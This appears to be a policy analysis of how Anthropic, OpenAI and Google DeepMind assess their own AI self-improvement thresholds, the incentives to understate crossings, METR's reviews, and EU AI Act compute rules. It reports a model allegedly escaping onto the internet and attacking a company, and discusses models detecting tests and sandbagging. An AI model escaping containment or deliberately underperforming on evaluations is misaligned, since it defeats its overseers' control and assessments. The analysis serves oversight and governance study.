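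Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. The company argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, a pause by Anthropic alone could make the world less safe, even if it made Anthropic's own models safer.

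Williams and Freund report a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is the same argument as the five premises about self-assessment, and here a developer accepts that it applied to its own policy. That is good evidence that the incentive existed, but it does not show that Anthropic ever acted on it.

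The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any competitor that was passing or about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If its executives agreed, they would have expected to lose less from crossing a threshold than the policy implied, and so had less motive to understate their models' capabilities.

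Critics objected most strongly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry more about the consequences. A company that had promised to pause would have faced intense scrutiny for going ahead without adequate safeguards, and they don't expect the same reaction to a company that acknowledges an unacceptable risk in a report and then justifies the release. They fear that other companies will drop their own commitments without adding the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

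Even so, they came to see the change more favourably. If Anthropic had retained the promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little to the risk already posed by others, whether or not that was true. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it would not follow.

The rewrite probably made honest determinations easier, but it did so by giving up the protection. Some of the old incentive also survives in a milder form, because a company that rates the overall risk as low avoids extra requirements. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must publish an analysis of the competition and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays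 a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

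The High level for AI self-improvement measures how much a model helps researchers, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. A company could therefore be well past the High level and still far from Anthropic's threshold.

OpenAI treats High as an early milestone. It wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research and security needed at the Critical level, because these take a long time to build. The only measure the framework specifies for High self-improvement is a set of security controls.

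In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, had not. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* for "admitting this rather than dodging".

However, the new rating added no security requirements for Astra. The framework requires the same High standard of security for models that reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February. Astra was also High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI may well have been candid, but this determination can't show how the company would behave if a rating imposed a heavy burden on it.

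A Critical rating has much larger consequences for OpenAI, because it would have to halt further development. One of the two ways a model can reach Critical is what OpenAI calls a "lagging indicator": a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace would have to be sustainable for several months. At one generation every four weeks, three months of evidence would cover about three generations, so OpenAI could confirm the acceleration only after much of what it feared had already happened.

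The lagging indicator also requires a much larger speedup than Anthropic's doubling. The two companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but on Anthropic's illustrative figures, five times the normal pace would produce a 59,049-fold gain in one year, compared with 81-fold for a doubling. A company whose research had sped up threefold would be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of the lagging indicator.

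The "leading indicator", a superhuman research-scientist agent, could come earlier, but OpenAI does not define it with a number. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that models already beat people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI should say what would make an agent superhuman in the relevant sense. The essay also notes that in the report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the framework's main risk categories without an outside evaluator. OpenAI had brought in outside testers for the other two, biology and cybersecurity. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether the threshold has been reached, because OpenAI has a large commercial interest in continuing development.

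One part of the framework raises capability estimates. If a model deliberately does worse on safety tests than it would in real use, OpenAI plans either to find a way to draw out its full ability or to assume a conservative upper bound. This could soon matter, because OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than the previous Astra. A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it, though recognising a test does not mean that it will.

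### What a Critical finding cost in practice

OpenAI has not rated any released model Critical for self-improvement, but its experience in cybersecurity gives some idea of what would happen after such a rating, because its framework requires the same halt for a Critical finding in either area.

In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts outside OpenAI thought the company might have crossed its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, as High. It could have argued that the Critical test covers flaws of every severity, so the model might have to be able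 to take deep control of an operating system to meet it.

Citing test results and expert assessments, OpenAI later announced a precautionary finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model, Astra. After more testing, the company declared on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met that threshold.

On August 28, a few days before the formal designation, OpenAI restarted a large training run it had paused, though some smaller runs were still on hold. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. By November the company had released two more models with the same Critical rating.

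This was possible because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard. OpenAI therefore influences how burdensome it is to cross the threshold, as well as the decision on whether it has been crossed. If OpenAI expects to write a standard it can soon meet, it has less reason to avoid finding that the threshold has been crossed.

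The episode is evidence that developers do not always avoid determinations that go against their interests. OpenAI declared that it had crossed its highest threshold and interrupted its training. But outsiders can see and investigate an attack on a real system, and experts were already pressing the company for an explanation. A model that had become a superhuman researcher inside OpenAI would leave far less public evidence.

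### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for accelerating AI research and automating it. Its acceleration threshold uses the word "substantially", whereas Anthropic uses a factor of two and OpenAI a factor of five. This leaves Google DeepMind more room for judgement, although a numerical threshold is only as precise as the measurements used to apply it.

The automation level resembles Anthropic's substitution test, but it requires roughly comparable costs, while Anthropic's test allows up to five times the cost. It is also ambiguous, because automating "any team" could mean replacing a single team somewhere in Google or replacing whichever team the company picks. Under the second, stricter reading, models could reach the level years later.

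Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests, which provide the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommended. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold for machine-learning research and so had reached neither level. That was a year before Anthropic and OpenAI announced crossing their own AI research thresholds, and the result is weak evidence of how Google's later models would score.

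If a model reaches one of the levels, Google DeepMind recommends stronger security and reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For the more advanced research capabilities, the 2025 version extended this review beyond public releases to large-scale use inside the company. That matters because automated research can speed up AI progress without a public release. The wider review could also be expensive, since a company that couldn't make the case would have to hold the model back from its own researchers.

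Some companies have not set a threshold for AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, set thresholds only for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. A developer without a threshold for AI research can't under-report crossing it, but its own policy also doesn't require it to look for dangerous capabilities in that area.

### Where the motive to understate is strongest

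OpenAI's Critical level would be the most burdensome for a company to reach, because it is the only one of these thresholds that calls for a halt whatever competitors are doing. The cybersecurity precedent suggests that the halt might be short. A halt over self-improvement could last longer, because OpenAI would need safeguards against a system that was improving itself and could perhaps outwit its monitors.

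Google DeepMind's automation level is probably the next most burdensome. It calls for security that can withstand attacks by a state, which is a large undertaking, and a failed safety case could keep the model from the people who would gain most from it. The company's acceleration level calls for weaker security and should be less burdensome.

The consequences for Anthropic of crossing the threshold depend on its rivals. While they are close behind and have weaker safeguards, a crossing brings publicity and perhaps an outside review, but no commitment to delay. If Anthropic were clearly ahead, finding that it had crossed the threshold could stop its development. A company that doubles its pace of development before anyone else might well pull ahead, so the consequences may not stay this limited.

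OpenAI's High level adds the least burden of any threshold for a company whose models already need the same security for other reasons. Both crossings that companies announced in November 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, were therefore at thresholds that add relatively little burden. This is what we would expect if the incentive argument were right, but two cases can't establish it, and the less burdensome thresholds are also easier to reach.

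The motive to understate should be strongest where crossing a threshold would set the company back most and the test for it is vague. At OpenAI, that is the boundary between High and Critical. The leading indicator leaves much more room for interpretation than the lagging one, because a fivefold pace of progress would be hard to hide. Suppose an agent designed and ran experiments better than any human but was worse than the best scientists at choosing which questions to study. OpenAI could classify it as a superhuman research scientist and halt development, or classify it as a very good assistant and continue.

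## How Anthropic judged its own threshold in 2026

Anthropic has left the fullest public record of a developer judging its own AI research threshold. It found in February 2026 that its models had not crossed the threshold, reworded the threshold in April and July, found again in August that its models had not crossed it, and declared a crossing in November. METR saw private evidence behind both negative findings and published its disagreements, so outsiders can check some of Anthropic's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

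### The survey behind the February finding

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, its policy still contained the entry-level researcher threshold, and the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. Anthropic shared the survey questions privately with METR, whose *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes them in detail.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if every employee had chosen that answer, their average estimate could have been 45%, which would be far from ruling the capability out. METR recommended adding an option for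 chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that some had been thinking of a different or easier standard, and that others thought less of the model on reflection. But one of the five never gave the lower answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would have said that 15 employees answered below 50% and one had not answered directly.

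Following up on surprising answers is sensible because people misread survey questions, but Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a more capable model. Suppose three employees had misread the question and answered too high, while three others had answered too low. Messaging only the high group would correct its errors and leave the low ones, which would bias the survey downward. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the messages, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

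The survey's wording leaned the same way. Its title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's label for the next safety level, and an opening note told employees that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample minor issues. It was more worried that the answer options were coarse and that employees might not be able to give calibrated answers at all, especially when judging how well a model they had barely used might perform with better tools.

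Anthropic published its first risk report later that month, after dropping the entry-level threshold. Anthropic still used the survey as evidence, reasoning that a model that can't easily replace a junior researcher can't automate research as a whole. This is a fair argument about full automation, but it doesn't address METR's objection that research could speed up greatly before then. METR gave the example of models that did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for doing so.

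METR still accepted the conclusion, based on outside evidence that included months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results, an analysis of how its staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes, all of which pointed to lower risk. The February finding was therefore probably right. But the method was weak, because a survey that counts a 45% chance as a "no" could easily have missed a model that had crossed the threshold.

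The criticism also came too late to affect the decision. METR began its review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and finished on April 27. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it asked for no redactions. METR expected the company to correct its account of the missing answer.

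### The April and July rewordings

While METR was reviewing the February report, Anthropic changed its definition of the remaining threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, defined "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the pace the company would expect if AI contributed little to its research. The doubling also had to be plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend had to be one that "could lead" to still faster progress. Anthropic described the version's revisions as mostly clarifications but acknowledged some substantive changes to this threshold.

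Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the threshold harder to cross from July 8. It added a second comparison, with the company's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, and required further acceleration to be likely rather than possible.

Anthropic changed the wording in July because the April version handled one case badly. Suppose that AI capabilities once grew 9-fold a year, but easy discoveries have run out and growth without AI would now be only 5-fold. With AI, growth is 25-fold. That is two years of the growth expected without AI in a single year, so it would meet the April version of the doubling. But it is only about 1.5 times as fast as the old 9-fold growth, and the July wording requires an 81-fold gain. Anthropic argued that if AI is mainly offsetting a slowdown, the trend may continue at its present pace. The company wants the threshold to mark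 the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

There are reasons to suspect that Anthropic moved the threshold as its models approached it. Both July changes raised the threshold, and they took effect one week before July 15, the date as of which Anthropic's next risk report would assess its models. The same two executives propose changes to the policy and determine whether models have reached the threshold.

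The case that Anthropic excluded may also have been real. Zinner reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, but believed that its models had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. If so, part of AI's contribution by mid-2026 was to prevent a slowdown. That contribution counts in full under the April wording, but counts for less under the July wording if the baseline includes the fast period in 2025, which depends on whether that period lasted for three generations of models. The public evidence does not establish that the August finding would have been different under the April wording.

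There is also good evidence that the change was a clarification. Anthropic published its reason and a marked-up copy of the changes. It kept the factor of two and the clause that counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one. A company that wanted more distance from the threshold could have changed either. The April text already tied the doubling to further acceleration, so the July text has the same aim but is stricter. Most importantly, Anthropic declared four months later that it had met the stricter version.

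The second reading fits the whole year better, although the July wording made a negative finding easier to defend in August. Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by applying the new definition only after its next report, or by publishing its August result under both definitions.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 30 days after the date it assessed, the longest gap its policy allows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, says the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with "noticeably less conviction" than before. One reason was that its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems.

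METR had run into the same difficulty with tests in June. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covers, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also relied on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

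Poor judgement of this kind is a good reason to think that a model can't replace a whole research staff, but it is weak evidence of how much the model speeds that staff up. The August finding therefore depended on whether the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic publicly answered "not yet", although it privately thought a doubling was plausible.

Little separated the two answers at METR's figure of 1.97. On the policy's illustrative baseline, a 1.97-fold acceleration gives about a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a doubling. That difference of about 6% is much smaller than the uncertainty in any available measure of AI progress. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

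Anthropic had a case for withholding the indicators, since competitors might learn from them how its research works. This was a weaker reason for withholding its uncertainty about the speed-up. Anthropic could have said that the speed-up was probably just under twofold, and possibly over, without revealing any training method. Readers would then have known that the company was at the edge of its own threshold.

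Few people inside Anthropic could have pointed out the difference. Until July, the policy required the company to share unredacted risk reports with all staff with regular security clearance. The July revision reduced this to at least 200 employees and gave the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said that some material was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The same revision requires it to disclose every redaction in the public version, but that rule does not cover a sentence that expresses less doubt than the private version.

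METR was closer to Anthropic on the determination itself. It considered a crossing plausible but the catastrophic risk low, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. These views are compatible, because a person who puts the chance of a crossing at 40% thinks it plausible and still leans against it, and a company can cross an early-warning threshold well before its models could cause a catastrophe.

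How a company must respond to a 40% chance of a crossing depends on who bears the burden of proof. Until the February rewrite, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. It could hardly have shown this with the August evidence, since it thought a crossing was plausible. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so leaning towards "no" was enough to treat it as unmet. This change probably helped the company more in August than the July rewording did.

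However, Anthropic had little to gain from finding that it had not crossed the threshold, mainly the avoidance of an awkward headline. A crossing could have made outside review compulsory, but METR had already started its investigation on August 12, two days before publication, with access to the private version. Mowshowitz criticised the Long-Term Benefit Trust for not requesting a review itself. A crossing would also have required no delay unless one of Anthropic's two competitive scenarios applied.

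### METR's estimate of the pace

METR's investigation lasted until October 29. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, its own forecasts and staff interviews. Brinsa notes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

The main published measurement comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought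 most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The judgement that the pace of progress had roughly doubled therefore rests on more than the index. Most of the METR team reached it after seeing evidence which Anthropic did not allow them to publish, and they said a true multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The unreleased models mattered a great deal, because they make a lasting change more likely. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change of pace. But Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was.

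METR also had to estimate how much of the increase came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, a figure it called subjective. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's policy does not count a doubling that mainly reflects certain causes, including extra staff.

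People who accept METR's central figures could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the policy can be read in more than one way. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The policy sets the threshold at double the rate that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". If this means the rate at which the company would be progressing today without AI, the threshold is 2.4, and Anthropic was still short of it in October. If it means the rate that the company would have projected from its earlier trend, a pace of 2 is enough. Cotra treats the threshold as double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and on that reading Anthropic had crossed it.

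The public can check very little of this. METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence but could not show them that evidence, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted material includes Anthropic's forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. He thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. If he is right, the redactions Anthropic made for commercial reasons make its acceleration look less certain than it is.

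### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. A company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. Between the two amendments, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

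| Date | Document | Noticing an acceleration | The threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards | No warning that a crossing was near |
| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic had already failed to notice one in time | The company "may imminently meet" it, but had not designated any current model as over it |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | Anthropic planned to publish more soon on acceleration | Mythos 5.2 had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
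| November 10 | Second amendment | Same admission as on November 2 | Anthropic had met it, judging by expected future models and its overall pace |

Anthropic denied on a Monday that its newest model had met the threshold, and told investors the next day that the company had met it. The statements are consistent because the system card covered only Mythos 5.2, while the second amendment concerned how quickly one model follows another. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its whole research staff. A company can still expect its next models to arrive twice as fast as before, even if none of its current models could run the research alone.

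The policy is right to allow a finding based on expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research that produced it is over. OpenAI's lagging indicator has the same weakness.

Whether a particular model or the company's pace of progress crossed the threshold could still affect which commitments apply. The requirement for outside review applies only to reports on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether the requirement applies if Anthropic finds that the company has crossed the threshold but no particular model has. One of the two commitments to delay covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a finding about future models could trigger it if the company also had a clear lead. The November 10 amendment drops the earlier statement that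 Anthropic had not designated any current model, but it does not designate one. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what the determination implied.

Outsiders also had difficulty finding the determination and could not check it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It had also redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment.

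According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic also said in the November 2 amendment that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight. It said it was considering a policy change to keep people in control of the models' development. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed the July version as the latest.

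The order of events suggests that METR may have influenced Anthropic's decision. METR's access ended on October 29, Anthropic issued its "imminently" warning on November 2, METR published its findings on November 5, and Anthropic declared the threshold crossed on November 10. Anthropic might equally have been responding to new results from its own models, since it said on November 2 that it was still assessing the data.

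### Applying the tests for bias

The February survey's title, opening note, table heading, answer options, one-sided follow-up and treatment of the missing answer all favoured a rule-out. Repeated errors in one direction are a sign of bias, but these were not independent, because they came from a single survey that the company designed to help decide whether it could rule the threshold out. A team that sincerely expected a negative result might have written the same questions. The July rewording and the public wording in August, which also made a crossing look further away, were separate decisions made months later.

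Anthropic also made statements that a company trying to hide its acceleration would have avoided. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and warned that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company presented such self-improvement to investors as the core of its business plan. These statements count against general concealment, but they are weaker evidence about the August figure, because a company can advertise that its research is getting faster and still prefer to keep its estimate below the threshold that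 triggers consequences.

A better test is to compare Anthropic's judgement with that of people who saw the same evidence and had no threshold to avoid. METR's researchers come close to fitting that description, and in July most of those involved also leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed. This is the strongest evidence that Anthropic's August determination was honest. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic chose which requests to grant and METR could have inherited errors in the company's data. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for future access, but it still published two critical reviews. By the second review, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR had sole control of its conclusions.

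The same comparison counts against the public wording, because METR had read the private report and preferred "roughly two". If Anthropic's incentives affected its August report, they probably influenced what it chose to publish, not its determination.

Looking for estimates that cluster below the threshold is less useful here. The figures from this period (1.5, 1.7, 1.9 and 1.97) are all under two, but honest estimates of a rising pace would also be under two until it crossed the threshold. A company trying to stay below the threshold would be expected to keep reporting 1.9, whereas Anthropic declared a crossing. By then, however, METR had publicly put the pace at about two, so another finding that the threshold had not been crossed would have been hard to defend.

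Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, is the Responsible Scaling Officer and one of the two people who make the determination. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

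The admission in the November 2 amendment suggests another explanation, which is that Anthropic noticed the acceleration late and so may have underestimated it unintentionally. This is believable, because METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. But it does not explain the August wording, because Anthropic had already written in the private version that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two.

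## Systemic-risk designation under the EU AI Act

Anthropic wrote the threshold that it judged itself against, and reworded it twice in the year it declared a crossing. Developers can't reword the threshold in the EU AI Act, because it is set in law, and the European Commission can overrule a developer that misclassifies its model. The Act's test is whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It doesn't single out automated AI research. Developers of models in this class have extra duties, which require them to judge the model a second time, against thresholds that they largely write themselves.

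### How the Act classifies a model

Article 51 automatically places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The level required by the automatic test is not fixed, and the Commission expects it to change as models improve, according to its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it will enforce the Act.

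Comparing every new model with the best ones would take a lot of testing and argument, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The July 2026 amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change this presumption. The consolidated texts in the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* mark no changes to either article.

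Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep checking its compute total during training and afterwards. In the notification, the developer gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how it calculated it.

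The developer can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A low estimate of capability would directly benefit the developer here, but the rules make that hard to exploit. The developer has the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission takes the view that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. Its duties also continue while the Commission considers the argument, so it gains nothing from delay. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves misleading.

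Anthropic's August 2026 finding would not have been enough to take a model out of the systemic-risk class under Article 52, because the company only leaned towards "no". A developer using this procedure would also have to tell the Commission that its model was not among the most advanced, while probably telling customers the opposite.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and training compute. Once six months have passed, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons. If a developer fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the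 model and fine the developer.

### Counting the operations

The developer estimates its own training compute, and the Commission suggests two methods. The first uses hardware records:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The second method uses the model's design. For many large language models,

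C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is 4% below the threshold. But half a trillion of those tokens came from an older Larkfield model of the same size, which generated 3 trillion tokens in total. Larkfield discarded the other 2.5 trillion. The Commission expects developers to count the compute they spend on private synthetic data, including data they discard. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the 3 trillion tokens add about 1.2 × 10^24. The total is 1.08 × 10^25, and Larkfield has to notify the Commission. If it had counted only the synthetic tokens it kept, the total would have been 9.8 × 10^24,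 which is below the threshold.

Hardware records would not necessarily show whether a training run exceeded the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 31 days, they perform about 1.07 × 10^25 operations at 40% of that peak and 9.6 × 10^24 at 36%.

Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 would therefore be acceptable even if the true count was as high as 1.27 × 10^25. The margin is for honest uncertainty, so Larkfield could not calculate 1.08 × 10^25 and then report 9.8 × 10^24. It could still choose the lowest utilisation figure it could defend, but it must document its assumptions, and an engineer at the Commission could redo the calculation. This discretion also matters only near the threshold, because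 a developer that used three times the threshold could not get below it with a 30% error.

The rules also let a developer leave some compute out of its count. In distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, the developer need not count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. It could spend 5 × 10^25 operations on a large model, keep that model in-house, and then spend 8 × 10^24 on producing outputs from it and training a smaller model on them. Only the second figure would count towards the smaller model, even if that was the one it sold. If the smaller model was nearly as good, the count would omit most of the compute that made it capable, although the Commission could still designate the model.

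Developers can also leave out of their compute count experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This covers most research into better training methods. Read literally, the exemption would not apply if AI systems ran the experiments and used the results to improve the next model without people in between. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so automated research might raise a developer's count. The guidelines don't specify how much of the compute from automated research to include.

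Automated research could also reduce the number of operations needed to train a model by improving algorithms. Anthropic says that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. On the company's illustrative figures, doubling the pace of progress would make algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year. A model that takes 2.7 × 10^26 operations today would then take only 10^25 a year later. The presumption would become less reliable as AI research sped up.

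The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, for example as algorithms improve. A model below 10^25 still legally belongs in the class from the moment it matches the most advanced models. But under the guidelines, its developer has no duty to notify anyone unless it made the model by modifying another that was already in the class, or the Commission has added further criteria. The developer would be left to decide for itself whether the model qualifies.

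### What designation costs

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Designation does not by itself delay a release or stop training. The largest developers already do much of this work under their own frameworks, so designation adds little work for them, just as Anthropic's public goals added little for Anthropic. It would add more for a smaller company approaching the threshold for the first time.

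The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it had a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be at most €60 million. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. Losing European customers could cost the developer more than the fine.

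The argument that developers will under-report is weak at the designation stage because crossing the threshold adds little burden for the companies most likely to do so, training compute is mostly a matter of calculation, and the Commission makes the final decision. A developer might understate an estimate very close to 10^25 floating-point operations, but it would gain little by doing so.

### The thresholds that developers write

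Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much. Developers can settle this by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it has warned that other developers may face more requests for information and model access.

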